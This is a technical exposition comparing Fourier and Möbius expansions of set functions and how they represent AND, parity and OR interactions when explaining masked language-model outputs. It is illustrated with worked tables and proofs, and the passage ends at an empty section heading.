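# Fourier and Möbius Bases: Which Interactions Each Represents Sparsely

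## Masked queries and the two expansions

Any real-valued function of on/off inputs is a weighted sum of functions from the Fourier basis, and also of functions from the Möbius basis. The Fourier basis functions are parities, whose value depends on whether an even or an odd number of chosen inputs are on. The Möbius basis functions are ANDs, which equal 1 when every chosen input is on and 0 otherwise. Computer scientists have long used the Fourier basis, also called the Walsh-Hadamard basis, to study Boolean functions and to learn functions from few evaluations. The Möbius basis comes from combinatorics and cooperative game theory. In game theory, each input indicates whether a player has joined a coalition, and the function gives what the coalition earns.

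Researchers now use both bases to try to explain machine-learning models. They mask parts of a model's input, record how the output changes, and expand the results in either the Fourier or the Möbius basis. They then treat the terms with large coefficients as the interactions behind the model's answer.

### One sentence, 64 runs

In *Learning to Understand*, Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) gave the film review "Her acting never fails to impress" to a version of the language model BERT fine-tuned to score reviews as positive or negative. Each of the review's six words can be kept or masked, meaning replaced with a filler such as the model's token for an unknown word, so there are 2^6 = 64 versions of the sentence. The unmasked sentence scores +0.98. Masking only "never" lowers the score to −0.96.

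A *mask* records these choices as a vector m with one entry per input, where m_i = 1 if the model sees input i and m_i = 0 if it sees the filler. The *value function* f(m) is the number obtained by running the model under mask m. For this kind of classifier, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use the logit of the positive class, the model's raw score before conversion to a probability. When the model writes text instead of choosing a label, they measure how likely it still finds its original answer after the masking. Inputs can also be regions of an image. They cut a photograph into a 6 × 8 grid and blurred cells, which gives 48 inputs and about 280 trillion possible masks.

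Every mask corresponds to the set of inputs it keeps. The mask (1,1,0,1,1,1) keeps words 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 and drops "never". A value function is therefore a *set function*, a rule that assigns a number to each subset of n items, and f(A) below means the value when the mask keeps exactly the inputs in A. Set functions also appear outside language models. *Learning Set Functions that are Sparse in Non-Orthogonal Fourier Bases* (Wendler, Amrollahi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who values a tablet at 2, a laptop at 2 and a tablet pen at 1. The tablet and pen together are worth 4, the laptop and pen 3, and the tablet and laptop only 2, since one can largely replace the other. All three together are worth 4, and the empty set is worth 0.

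### The Möbius expansion

The Möbius expansion writes the value under a mask that keeps the set A as a plain sum:

$$f(A) = \sum_{S \subseteq A} I(S).$$

Each subset S of the inputs has one coefficient I(S), which game theorists call its Harsanyi dividend. It enters the sum only if the mask keeps all of S. Masking two of the six words in the review leaves only the 16 coefficients that belong to subsets of the other four.

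To find the coefficients from the runs, take an alternating sum:

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|} f(T).$$

The Möbius coefficient of the empty set is f(∅), the output with everything masked. For one input it is f({i}) − f(∅), the change from adding that input to a fully masked prompt. For a pair it is f({i,j}) − f({i}) − f({j}) + f(∅), the change from adding both inputs minus the sum of their separate changes. The shopper's tablet and pen get 4 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 1, and her tablet and laptop get 2 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −2, so a pair's coefficient is positive when the goods are complements and negative when they are substitutes.

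Why does this always work, and with only one possible answer? There are 2^n masks, hence 2^n equations, and 2^n unknown coefficients. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) proves uniqueness by putting the sets in order of size. The equation for f(∅) contains only I(∅). The equation for f({1}) contains I(∅), already known, and I({1}). Each later equation brings in exactly one new unknown, the coefficient of the full kept set, with a factor of 1 in front of it:

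$$I(A) = f(A) - \sum_{S \subsetneq A} I(S).$$

So one can solve the system from the bottom up without dividing by zero. The AND functions therefore form a basis, meaning the coefficients determine all 2^n outputs and vice versa.

### The Fourier expansion

In the Fourier expansion every coefficient contributes under every mask, and the mask only sets its sign:

$$f(A) = \sum_{S} F(S)\,(-1)^{|S \cap A|}.$$

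The sum runs over all 2^n subsets S, and |S ∩ A| is the number of inputs in S that the mask keeps. An even number gives a plus and an odd number a minus. The inverse is an average over all masks, with the same signs:

$$F(S) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{A} (-1)^{|S \cap A|} f(A).$$

F(∅) is the mean output over all masks. Each other coefficient F(S) measures how the output varies, on average, with the parity of the number of kept inputs in S. In the film review, the Möbius coefficient of the pair "never" and "fails" depends only on the four runs that mask the other four words, while the pair's Fourier coefficient depends on all 64 runs.

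Notation varies between sources. O'Donnell's standard textbook, *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, codes inputs as +1 and −1, so that a parity is a product of inputs. If +1 stands for "masked", this gives exactly the expansion above. If +1 stands for "kept", every coefficient over an odd number of inputs changes sign, but the same coefficients are nonzero. The letter F is more confusing than the sign convention, because it denotes Fourier coefficients in *SPEX* and Möbius coefficients in *Learning to Understand*, two papers with the same first author.

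### Orthogonality

Both expansions are exact and unique, but only the parities are *orthogonal* to one another. Two functions are orthogonal if their product averages to zero over all 2^n masks, with each mask equally likely.

The product of the parities over S and T is the parity over the inputs that belong to exactly one of the two sets, because an input in both contributes its sign twice and the signs cancel. If S and T differ, at least one such input exists, and the masks can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only on that input. The product is +1 on one mask in each pair and −1 on the other, so its average over all masks is zero. If S and T are the same set, the product is always 1. The parities are therefore orthonormal, which makes them linearly independent. There are 2^n of them, and functions on n switches form a space of dimension 2^n, so the parities are a basis for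 that space. This proves that the Fourier expansion is unique without solving any equations, and orthonormality also makes the inverse a simple average.

The product of the AND over S and the AND over T is 1 exactly when the mask keeps every input in S∪T. This happens with probability 2^(−|S∪T|), which is never zero, so no two ANDs are orthogonal. For instance, the AND over {1,2} and the AND over {1,2,3} have a cosine of about 0.71, which corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees. In *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials*, Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026) call this overlap "coherence" and point out that it rules out standard compressed sensing, a family of methods for recovering a short expansion from few measurements. The parities also stop being orthogonal if the masks keep each input with a probability other than one half.

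### Two words, four numbers

A small example shows how differently the two expansions can describe the same behaviour. It masks only "never" and "fails" and keeps the other four words of the review. The outputs below are invented, but they copy the pattern Kang and colleagues found in BERT, where each word is strongly negative alone and the pair is strongly positive.

| Words kept (the set S) | Output f(S) | Möbius I(S) | Fourier F(S) |
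|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| "never" | −1 | −3 | −1.5 |
| "fails" | −3 | −5 | −0.5 |
| both | 6 | 12 | 3 |

The Möbius column follows a template in *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023). Its entries are the base value, two differences from it, and 6 − (−1) − (−3) + 2 = 12 for the pair. The Fourier entry for "never" is (2 + 1 − 3 − 6)/4 = −1.5, which reverses the signs of the two outputs with "never" present. The whole Möbius column adds up to the output with both words kept, 2 − 3 − 5 + 12 = 6. The Fourier column adds up to the same output after the signs of the two single-word terms are reversed, 1 + 1.5 + 0.5 + 3 = 6.

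By its Möbius coefficient, "never" is a negative word here, because adding it while "fails" is masked lowers the output by 3. By its Fourier coefficient, it is a positive one. Adding "never" changes the output by −3 when "fails" is masked and by +9 when "fails" is present, an average of +3, and this average always equals −2 times F({never}). Both coefficients are correct for the same four runs, but the Möbius coefficient measures the effect of "never" only when "fails" is masked, while the Fourier coefficient reflects the average over both cases. Kang and colleagues report in *SPEX* that methods that score one word at a time assign positive sentiment to both "never" and "fails" in this review.

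The table also shows that the Fourier basis is orthogonal. The squared Fourier coefficients sum to 12.5, the mean of the squared outputs, whereas the squared Möbius coefficients sum to 182. The best least-squares approximation over the four masks without a pair term keeps the other three Fourier coefficients unchanged. In the AND basis, the same approximation has coefficients −1, 3 and 1 instead of 2, −3 and −5, so removing the pair term changes all the other coefficients.

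### Converting one into the other

No new runs of the model are necessary to pass from one expansion to the other. For a single input, the sign (−1)^m equals 1 − 2m, as one can check by putting in 0 and 1. A parity over T is a product of such factors, and multiplying it out gives one AND for every subset S of T, with weight (−2)^|S|. Collecting everything that lands on the same AND yields

$$I(S) = (-2)^{|S|} \sum_{T \supseteq S} F(T).$$

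In the other direction m equals (1 − (−1)^m)/2, and the same steps yield

$$F(S) = (-1)^{|S|} \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{I(T)}{2^{|T|}}.$$

Grabisch and Labreuche (2016), in *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria*, derive both formulas differently. They insert the Möbius expansion into the Fourier average and show that only the terms for sets containing S remain. For the table above, the first formula gives I({never}) = −2 × (−1.5 + 3) = −3, and the second gives F({never}) = −(−3/2 + 12/4) = −1.5.

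The *order* of a term is the number of inputs in its set S, and the *degree* of a function is the largest order that has a nonzero coefficient. The degree is the same in both bases because the sum in each formula runs only over sets that contain S. If a function has no Fourier terms above order d, it has no Möbius terms above order d, and the reverse also holds. At order d, only the term for S itself remains in the sum, so I(S) is (−2)^d times F(S).

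Unlike degree, *exact sparsity*, the number of nonzero coefficients, can differ between the two bases. The shopper's valuation has degree 2 in both, but it takes five Möbius terms and six Fourier terms. The extra Fourier term is the constant, which is her average value over all eight baskets, 2.25. The Möbius constant is zero because an empty basket is worth nothing to her.

The number of nonzero terms matters in practice because it affects how many runs are needed to find them. Evaluating every mask takes 2^n runs, which is infeasible for a prompt of even 100 words (roughly 10^30 runs). Wendler and colleagues give an algorithm that, under mild conditions, finds all k nonzero coefficients in bases closely related to the ANDs from at most nk − k log₂ k + k evaluations. With 100 inputs and 50 nonzero coefficients, that is fewer than 4,800. The guarantee holds only for functions that are sparse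 in the chosen basis, and they stress that a function can be sparse in the Fourier basis but not in theirs, or the reverse.

*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) uses the Möbius transform to extract AND and OR interactions from language models. It reports that an input usually yields 50 to 150 of these interactions, and it cites this sparsity as one reason to regard them as the primitive patterns of a model's inference.

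But the number of terms depends on the basis. An AND of k inputs takes one Möbius term and 2^k Fourier terms, while a parity of k inputs takes one Fourier term and 2^k Möbius terms. Both expansions reproduce every output exactly, and a few lines of arithmetic convert either into the other. Which functions have few terms in one basis and many in the other, and which basis needs fewer terms for the functions that real models compute?

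## Why an AND is one Möbius term and a parity one Fourier term

The parity of input i by itself is $x_i = (-1)^{m_i}$, which is −1 if the mask keeps the input and +1 if not, so $x_i = 1 - 2m_i$ and $m_i = (1 - x_i)/2$. An AND is a product of m's, which is one Möbius term, and a parity is a product of x's, which is one Fourier term. Substituting for each factor and multiplying out gives the terms of either product in the other basis.

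### An AND in the Fourier basis

Let K be a set of k inputs. The AND over K is the product of its m's, so

$$\prod_{i\in K} m_i=\prod_{i\in K}\frac{1-x_i}{2}=\frac{1}{2^k}\sum_{S\subseteq K}(-1)^{|S|}\prod_{i\in S}x_i.$$

Multiplying out the k brackets gives 2^k terms, one for each way of picking either 1 or $-x_i$ from every bracket. Each term contains a different parity, so none combine or cancel, and the AND has exactly 2^k nonzero Fourier coefficients, one for each subset of K. Each coefficient has size 2^(−k) and is positive for subsets of even size and negative for subsets of odd size. Their absolute values sum to 1.

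For three inputs the formula reads

$$m_1m_2m_3=\tfrac18\,(1-x_1-x_2-x_3+x_1x_2+x_1x_3+x_2x_3-x_1x_2x_3).$$

If the mask keeps all three inputs, every x is −1, so all eight terms in the bracket equal +1 and the total is 8/8 = 1. If the mask drops input 1, then $x_1 = 1$ and the terms cancel in pairs, whatever the mask does to inputs 2 and 3. The term 1 cancels $-x_1$, $-x_2$ cancels $x_1x_2$, and the other four cancel in the same way. The same argument applies to inputs 2 and 3, so the total is 0 on all seven settings that drop at least one input.

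The absolute values of the Fourier coefficients also sum to 1 for a wider class of functions. Chattopadhyay, Garg and Sherif (2020), in *Towards Stronger Counterexamples to the Log-Approximate-Rank Conjecture*, use this property for functions that equal 1 on a subspace, meaning the set of masks that satisfy a list of parity conditions, and 0 elsewhere. With c independent conditions, such a function is a product of c factors of the form (1 ± parity)/2, so it has 2^c Fourier coefficients of size 2^(−c). An AND of k inputs has one condition per input, so c = k. For example, a function of ten inputs that equals 1 if the mask keeps an even number of the first five and an even number of the last five has two conditions and four Fourier terms, while the AND of the same ten inputs has 1,024 terms. The number of Fourier terms grows with the number of independent conditions, and one condition can cover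 any number of inputs.

### A parity in the Möbius basis

The reverse substitution gives

$$\prod_{i\in K} x_i=\prod_{i\in K}(1-2m_i)=\sum_{S\subseteq K}(-2)^{|S|}\prod_{i\in S}m_i.$$

Again there are 2^k terms and none cancels, but the coefficients now differ in size. The coefficient of a subset S has size 2^|S|, from 1 for the empty set up to 2^k for K itself. Each bracket contributes a factor of 1 + 2 to the sum of absolute values, so the total is 3^k.

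With a, b and c for the three mask entries, the parity of three inputs is

$$(1-2a)(1-2b)(1-2c)=1-2(a+b+c)+4(ab+ac+bc)-8abc,$$

and the absolute values are 1 + 6 + 12 + 8 = 27. Programmers usually want an XOR that returns 0 or 1 instead of ±1. It equals one half of 1 minus the parity:

$$a\oplus b\oplus c=a+b+c-2(ab+ac+bc)+4abc.$$

The 0/1 parity of three inputs has seven Möbius terms, with weight 1 on each single input, −2 on each pair and 4 on all three together. If the mask keeps two inputs, the terms sum to 2 − 2 = 0, and if it keeps all three, they sum to 3 − 6 + 4 = 1. There is no eighth term because the function is 0 under the empty mask. In the Fourier basis, the same function has two terms, a constant of 1/2 and the three-way parity with weight −1/2.

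The coefficients double in magnitude with each order because the Möbius expansion starts from the fully masked prompt, and each new coefficient is the difference between the parity and the sum of the lower-order terms. The parity is always +1 or −1, and it is +1 with every input masked. Keeping one input changes it to −1, so every single-input coefficient is −2. For two inputs, the lower-order terms sum to 1 − 2 − 2 = −3 but the parity is +1, so the pair coefficient is +4. For three inputs, they sum to 1 − 6 + 12 = 7 but the parity is −1, so the coefficient is −8. For ten inputs, they sum to −1,023 but the parity is +1, so the coefficient is +1,024.

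If f has Möbius coefficients I(S), the absolute values of its Fourier coefficients sum to at most Σ|I(S)|, because each AND term has Fourier coefficients whose absolute values sum to exactly |I(S)|. But converting from Fourier to Möbius can increase the sum of absolute values by a factor of 3^d, where d is the degree.

### Local and global functions

Erginbas and colleagues explain the mismatch by calling ANDs local and parities global. An AND over ten inputs is nonzero on only one mask in 1,024. Flipping one of the ten changes its value only if the mask keeps the other nine, which happens on one mask in 512. A parity over the same ten inputs is never zero, and flipping any one of them always changes its value.

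If 1,000 random masks each keep every input with probability one half, there is about a 38% chance that none of them switches on the ten-input AND, in which case the runs can't reveal it. Every run still contributes to the estimate of every Fourier coefficient.

A short argument shows that the trouble with ANDs is general. Let f be nonzero on N of the 2^n masks, let r be its number of nonzero Fourier coefficients, and let M be its largest absolute value. Each Fourier coefficient is an average of ±f over all masks, so its size is at most NM/2^n. At the mask where f reaches ±M, the r terms must add up to that value, so M is at most r × NM/2^n. Dividing by M gives

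$$r\cdot N\ \ge\ 2^n.$$

A function that is nonzero on few masks must have many Fourier terms. An AND over k of the n inputs is nonzero on 2^(n−k) masks, so it needs at least 2^k Fourier terms, and the substitution above shows that 2^k are enough. A parity is the opposite extreme, with one Fourier term (r = 1) and nonzero values on all 2^n masks (N = 2^n).

The number of masks on which a function is nonzero does not determine how many Möbius terms it has. The AND over a single input is nonzero on half of all masks and the AND over all n inputs on only one, yet each is one term. Every AND equals 1 on the fully kept mask. The product of the factors $(1-m_i)$ over k inputs, which is nonzero only where the mask drops all of them, has 2^k terms in both the Fourier and Möbius bases. Recoding "masked" as 1 reduces it to one Möbius term.

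### How many terms a conversion can add

Suppose f has s nonzero Möbius coefficients and degree d. Each AND expands into at most 2^d parities over subsets of its own set, so f has at most s·2^d Fourier terms. Each parity likewise expands into ANDs over subsets of its own set, so a function of degree d with s Fourier terms has at most s·2^d Möbius terms.

How close a function comes to the bound depends on how its sets overlap. Fifty ANDs with positive weights, each over five inputs and with no input in common, share only the constant term, so they produce 50 × 31 + 1 = 1,551 Fourier terms against a bound of 1,600. Overlap can reduce the number much further. Erginbas and colleagues apply their algorithms to hypergraphs, graphs whose edges may join more than two vertices, by counting the edges that survive when some vertices are removed. In an ordinary graph with 100 vertices and 1,000 edges,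 this count has one Möbius term per edge, because an edge survives only if both its ends do. The bound allows 4,000 Fourier terms, but because edges share vertices, there are at most 1,101: 1,000 pairs, up to 100 single vertices and one constant.

Cancellation can reduce the number of Fourier terms much more than overlap does. A parity of k variables is a weighted sum of 2^k ANDs of degree at most k, for which the bound is 4^k Fourier terms, but the sum has only one.

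| Order d | Fourier terms of one AND (also Möbius terms of one parity) | Size of each Fourier coefficient of the AND | Sum of absolute Möbius coefficients of the parity | Fourier terms of 50 separate ANDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.25 | 9 | 151 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.125 | 27 | 351 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.031 | 243 | 1,551 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.00098 | 59,049 | 51,151 |

For pairwise interactions, the choice of basis barely affects the number of terms. The shopper's valuation had five Möbius terms and six Fourier terms. For interactions among five inputs, the choice can determine whether a search is feasible, and for ten it almost always does. Of the two algorithms that Erginbas and colleagues propose, the one that needs fewer queries uses a number that grows as s·d·log(n/d), where s is the number of Möbius terms and d is the order of the ANDs. Raising the order from 5 to 10 therefore somewhat less than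 doubles the number of queries, but it multiplies the number of Fourier terms that a Fourier-based method would have to list by 32. For a function made of parities, it is the number of Möbius terms that grows exponentially with order.

How much the choice of basis matters for language models depends on how many inputs interact at once. Kang and colleagues designed SPEX, which searches in the Fourier basis, to identify terms of up to about five inputs, because most of the terms they encountered had fewer than five. A single AND of five words would produce 32 Fourier coefficients, each 1/32 the size of the AND's weight. Whether they need all 32 depends on how much error they accept.

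### What the choice of basis cannot change

The *support* of an expansion is the collection of sets with nonzero coefficients, and its *downward closure* consists of those sets and all their subsets. If the support contains only {1,2,3} and {4}, the closure has nine members: the eight subsets of {1,2,3} and the set {4}. A *maximal* set is a member of the support that no other member contains.

The Fourier and Möbius supports of a function can be very different, but their downward closures are always identical. By the earlier formula, I(S) is (−2)^|S| times the sum of F(T) over every T that contains S. If S lies outside the closure of the Fourier support, every F(T) in that sum is 0, so I(S) = 0. Every set in the Möbius support therefore lies in the Fourier closure, and so do its subsets. The formula that goes from Möbius to Fourier also sums only over sets that contain S, so the same argument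 gives the opposite inclusion. *ProxySPEX* (2025), a later interaction-finding method that also works in the Fourier basis, lists the formula for I(S) in an appendix, together with conversions to nine other scores.

So the two bases share their maximal sets as well as their degree. For a maximal set of any size, the only surviving term in the sum is T = S, and the rule for terms of the highest order holds for it too:

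$$I(S)=(-2)^{|S|}F(S).$$

Therefore, only proper subsets of the maximal sets can have a nonzero coefficient in one basis and a zero coefficient in the other. In the two-word table for the film review, the pair "never" and "fails" is maximal, and its Möbius coefficient of 12 is four times its Fourier coefficient of 3.

For a maximal set S, the Möbius coefficient I(S) equals the Fourier coefficient multiplied by (−2)^|S|. The alternating sum of outputs that defines I(S) masks everything outside S. If we instead keep some other inputs C throughout, the result is the sum of I(R) over all sets R that contain S and otherwise only members of C. The Möbius coefficient is this result with C empty, and the Fourier coefficient multiplied by (−2)^|S| is its average over all choices of C. If S is maximal, no larger R contributes, so the result is I(S) for every C and the two measurements agree. They can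 differ only when S is part of a larger interaction. In the review, the two measurements of "never" differ because its effect depends on "fails". The two measurements of the pair agree because no larger interaction in that table contains it.

A function of three inputs shows how differently the subsets can come out. Buhrman and de Wolf, in *Communication Complexity Lower Bounds by Polynomials*, use the polynomial a + b + c − ab − ac − bc in a counterexample about symmetric functions. It equals 1 if the mask keeps one or two of the three inputs, and 0 if it keeps none or all. In parities the same function is

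$$\tfrac34-\tfrac14\,(x_1x_2+x_1x_3+x_2x_3).$$

The Möbius expansion has terms for the three single inputs but no constant, while the Fourier expansion has a constant but no single-input terms. Both contain the three pairs, with coefficients of −1 in the Möbius expansion and −1/4 in the Fourier expansion, which differ by the required factor of 4. An analyst would conclude from the Möbius expansion that each input matters by itself and from the Fourier expansion that only pairs matter, although both expansions are exact.

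Both counts must lie between the number of maximal sets and the size of the closure. In this example those bounds are three and seven, and the actual counts are six and four. If the Fourier support equals its closure, converting to the Möbius basis cannot add a term and may remove many, as it does for an AND. *ProxySPEX* measures how close models come to this case with a "strong hierarchy rate", the share of the largest Fourier coefficients for which the coefficients of all subsets are also among the largest.

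*ProxySPEX* uses the closure to search for the mask that maximizes its sparse Fourier approximation of the model. It converts the approximation to the Möbius basis and replaces each AND with a variable that must be 0 or 1. Two kinds of linear constraint make each variable behave like its AND. The variable cannot be 1 unless the variables of all its subsets are 1, and it must be 1 if all its single inputs are. An ordinary integer-programming solver can then search for the best mask. But the program needs a variable for every set in the closure, so s Fourier terms of order d may require almost s·2^d variables.

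These invariants depend on which coefficients are exactly zero, and a real network's outputs almost never make a coefficient exactly zero. If the coefficient over all n inputs is 0.0001 instead of 0, the full set is the only maximal set, its closure contains all 2^n subsets, and the theorem gives no information about any interaction of interest. The invariants are informative for an idealised function, such as a logical rule, or for a short list of terms already fitted to the model.

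### Term counts as matrix ranks

Communication complexity studies how many bits two parties must exchange to compute a function of inputs they hold separately. Theorists in this field have shown that the number of terms a function has in each basis equals the rank of a matrix, so both sparsities can be defined without writing down either expansion.

We can combine two masks u and v with XOR, which keeps an input if exactly one of them keeps it, or with AND, which keeps an input if both do. Each operation gives a table with a row for every u and a column for every v, where each entry is f of the combined mask. The rank of the table is the smallest number of products, each a function of u times a function of v, that add up to it.

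A parity evaluated at u XOR v equals the parity at u times the parity at v, because an input that both masks keep contributes two minus signs, which cancel. Put into the Fourier expansion, this gives

$$f(u\oplus v)=\sum_S F(S)\,(-1)^{|S\cap u|}\,(-1)^{|S\cap v|},$$

where u and v also stand for the sets of inputs they keep. Each nonzero coefficient supplies one product, and since the parities are linearly independent, no shorter sum exists. The rank of the XOR table is therefore the number of nonzero Fourier coefficients. Tsang, Wong and colleagues (2013), in *Fourier sparsity, spectral norm, and the Log-rank conjecture*, state this result and credit it to earlier work of 1999.

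The AND table works the same way. The mask u AND v keeps all of S exactly when u and v both do, so the AND over S also splits into a product. The rank of this table is the number of nonzero Möbius coefficients. *Log-rank and lifting for AND-functions* (Knop, Lovett and colleagues, 2020) gives a short proof. Buhrman and de Wolf had proved it earlier using the function that tests whether two sets are disjoint, whose table has full rank 2^n and whose polynomial contains all 2^n possible terms. If some f with k terms had a table of rank below k, one could rescale its terms to match those of disjointness, add the 2^n − k missing terms, and so write disjointness as a sum of fewer than 2^n products, which would contradict its full rank.

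One input is enough to see both ranks. Take the function f(m) = m, the smallest AND, and f(m) = (−1)^m, the smallest parity:

| Function | XOR table | Rank | AND table | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m | $\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$ | 2 | $\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ | 1 |
| (−1)^m | $\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$ | 1 | $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$ | 2 |

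For k inputs, each table is the Kronecker product of k copies of the small one, so every entry is a product of k small entries and the ranks multiply. The ranks are therefore 2^k and 1 for the AND, and 1 and 2^k for the parity. These match the numbers of Fourier and Möbius terms, respectively, and are obtained here without expanding either function.

The mismatch also appears in how many bits Alice and Bob must exchange when Alice holds u and Bob holds v. To compute the parity of u XOR v over k inputs, Alice sends the parity of her k bits, and Bob XORs it with the parity of his. The AND of u XOR v is 1 only if their masks differ at all k positions. If Bob flips his bits, this becomes a test of whether two strings are equal. A deterministic protocol needs at least log₂ of the rank in bits, here k, so for k = 10 they can do little better than have Alice send her whole string. If the masks are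 combined with AND instead, Alice needs to send only one bit for the AND, but the parity becomes the inner product of the two strings modulo 2, which requires k bits.

A function's complexity can also be measured by the smallest number of ANDs whose values determine its output. Mande, Sanyal and Sherif (2021), in *One-way communication complexity and non-adaptive decision trees*, compare this number with the number of Möbius terms, r, for functions with outputs 0 and 1. It lies between log₂ r and r. The r ANDs in the Möbius expansion are enough, since their values give the output. The lower limit holds because a product of ANDs is the AND over the union of their sets. This means q ANDs have at most 2^q products, and every Möbius term of f must be among them. So a function with 1,000 Möbius terms may be determined by as few as ten ANDs. The XOR of ten inputs, for example, has 1,023 Möbius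 terms but is determined by ten single-input ANDs. For the Fourier basis, Mande and colleagues quote Sanyal's result that a function with two output values and r Fourier terms depends on at most about √r log r parities.

If the log-rank conjecture is true, a function with a short expansion also takes little communication to compute. Lovász and Saks conjectured in 1988 that the number of bits Alice and Bob need is at most a polynomial in the logarithm of the rank. For AND tables, Knop and colleagues prove this up to a factor of log n. They show, as the key step, that for any function with outputs 0 and 1 and r Möbius terms, some set of inputs of size on the order of (log r)^5 overlaps every term except the constant. Dropping those inputs sets all of these terms to zero, so the output stays at f(∅) whichever other inputs are kept. For XOR tables, the general bound of Tsang and colleagues grows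 roughly as the square root of the rank, which is far from a polynomial in its logarithm.

These theorems are hard to apply to model outputs. With r = 1,000, (log₂ r)^5 is about 100,000, more than the number of inputs in most masking experiments. The proof also relies on the function taking few values, and a logit takes many. For example, a sum of 100 single-input effects has 100 Möbius terms, and the only set of inputs that overlaps all of them is the full set of 100. Knop and colleagues extend their result to functions with v different output values, but the bound is multiplied by v^4. A logit may take a different value under nearly every mask, and the extended bound is then larger than the total number of inputs.

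## OR, redundancy and which mask state is coded as one

An AND of kept inputs is a single Möbius term only because the mask writes 1 for "kept" and 0 for "masked". An experimenter could instead write 1 for "masked" without changing the model's output on any run. This choice is called an input's *polarity*, and it can differ from input to input. Changing it alters only the signs of Fourier coefficients, but it can turn two Möbius terms into a thousand. The OR function, which describes inputs that can replace one another, shows this most clearly.

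### The OR of k inputs

The OR over a set K of k inputs equals 1 if the mask keeps at least one of them and 0 if it drops them all. The product of the factors $1-m_i$ equals 1 exactly when the mask drops them all, so

$$\mathrm{OR}_K=1-\prod_{i\in K}(1-m_i)=\sum_{\emptyset\neq S\subseteq K}(-1)^{|S|+1}\prod_{i\in S}m_i.$$

Multiplying out the product gives 2^k terms of size 1. Its constant term cancels the leading 1, and the other 2^k − 1 terms remain, with weight +1 for sets of odd size and −1 for sets of even size. For three inputs a, b and c the result is

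$$a+b+c-ab-ac-bc+abc.$$

If the mask keeps two inputs, the terms sum to 2 − 1 = 1, and if it keeps all three, they sum to 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

Suppose three documents each contain the answer to a question, and a model needs only one of them to answer it. The model's Möbius expansion has positive coefficients for the three single documents and the triple, and negative coefficients for the three pairs. The negative coefficients only correct for counting the same answer twice, but an analyst could easily mistake them for interference between pairs of documents.

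Now write $\bar m_i = 1-m_i$, which is 1 if the mask drops input i. The same function becomes

$$\mathrm{OR}_K=1-\prod_{i\in K}\bar m_i,$$

a constant and one AND of masked inputs. Chattopadhyay, Dahiya and Lovett (2025), in *Exact versus Approximate Representations of Boolean Functions in the De Morgan Basis*, give both counts: 2^n − 1 terms for the OR of n inputs in the usual basis and two terms in what they call the fully shifted basis. For ten inputs, that is 1,023 terms against two.

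The Fourier expansion follows from $1-m_i=(1+x_i)/2$:

$$\mathrm{OR}_K=1-\frac{1}{2^k}\sum_{S\subseteq K}\prod_{i\in S}x_i.$$

The constant coefficient of an OR over k inputs is 1 − 2^(−k), and every other coefficient is −2^(−k). The OR therefore has 2^k Fourier terms, as many as an AND over the same inputs, and its non-constant coefficients have the same magnitude as the AND's. The AND's coefficients alternate in sign with the size of the set instead of all being negative.

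Random masks miss a large OR as often as a large AND. Ten redundant inputs look irrelevant unless some sampled mask drops all ten at once.

### What a change of polarity does

To flip the polarity of input i, replace $m_i$ by $\bar m_i$ in the coding. The parity of that input changes from $x_i=1-2m_i$ to $1-2\bar m_i=-x_i$. Every parity that includes i therefore changes sign, and every other parity stays as it was. If we flip a whole set P of inputs, the new Fourier coefficients are

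$$F'(S)=(-1)^{|S\cap P|}F(S).$$

No coefficient becomes zero or stops being zero, and none changes size. The number of Fourier terms is the same in all 2^n polarities.

Kang and colleagues use this rule, which they call the shift property, in the SPEX algorithm. They XOR every mask with a fixed vector p, which has the same effect as flipping the polarity of the inputs in p. If an isolated large coefficient changes sign under this shift, its unknown set contains an odd number of the inputs in p. They can identify the whole set with a number of well-chosen shifts that grows only with the logarithm of n.

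The Möbius coefficients behave differently. Pair each set R that does not contain i with the set R ∪ {i}, and substitute $m_i=1-\bar m_i$. The term for R ∪ {i} splits into two, one with $\bar m_i$ and a reversed sign, and one without it that joins the term for R:

$$I'(R\cup\{i\})=-I(R\cup\{i\}),\qquad I'(R)=I(R)+I(R\cup\{i\}).$$

Flipping input i only changes the sign of the coefficient for each set that contains i. For a set R that does not contain i, the coefficient can change from zero to nonzero or from nonzero to zero. If I(R ∪ {i}) is zero, the coefficients of R and R ∪ {i} stay the same. If it is nonzero, one or both of the two coefficients are nonzero before the flip, and the same is true after it. One flip can therefore at most double or halve the number of Möbius terms.

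For the OR of three inputs, flipping one input at a time gives the following counts:

| Inputs with "masked" coded as 1 | Möbius expansion | Möbius terms | Fourier terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | $a+b+c-ab-ac-bc+abc$ | 7 | 8 |
| a | $1-\bar a+\bar ab+\bar ac-\bar abc$ | 5 | 8 |
| a, b | $1-\bar a\bar b+\bar a\bar bc$ | 3 | 8 |
| a, b, c | $1-\bar a\bar b\bar c$ | 2 | 8 |

An AND of three inputs has one Möbius term, which becomes two, four and eight terms as we flip which mask state is coded as one for one, two and three of its inputs. Flipping inputs never makes a parity sparser, because it changes at most the sign of the whole function. The parity of k inputs therefore has 2^k Möbius terms in all 2^n codings of the n inputs.

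Chattopadhyay, Dahiya and Lovett define one shifted basis for each choice of which inputs enter as $m_i$ and which as $\bar m_i = 1-m_i$. Mixed codings are useful when one input cancels the effect of another. Suppose a model outputs 1 only when word a is present and word b is absent. This function, $m_a(1-m_b)$, takes two Möbius terms in the usual coding and one after flipping b alone. Flipping both inputs gives $\bar m_b-\bar m_a\bar m_b$, which has two terms again.

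Polarity can't change the maximal sets. Flipping which mask state is coded as one leaves the Fourier support unchanged, and the Möbius support has the same downward closure as the Fourier support in every polarity. The Möbius coefficient of a maximal set can change sign but not size. In the table above, the set {a, b, c} has a coefficient of size 1 in every row.

### Reference states

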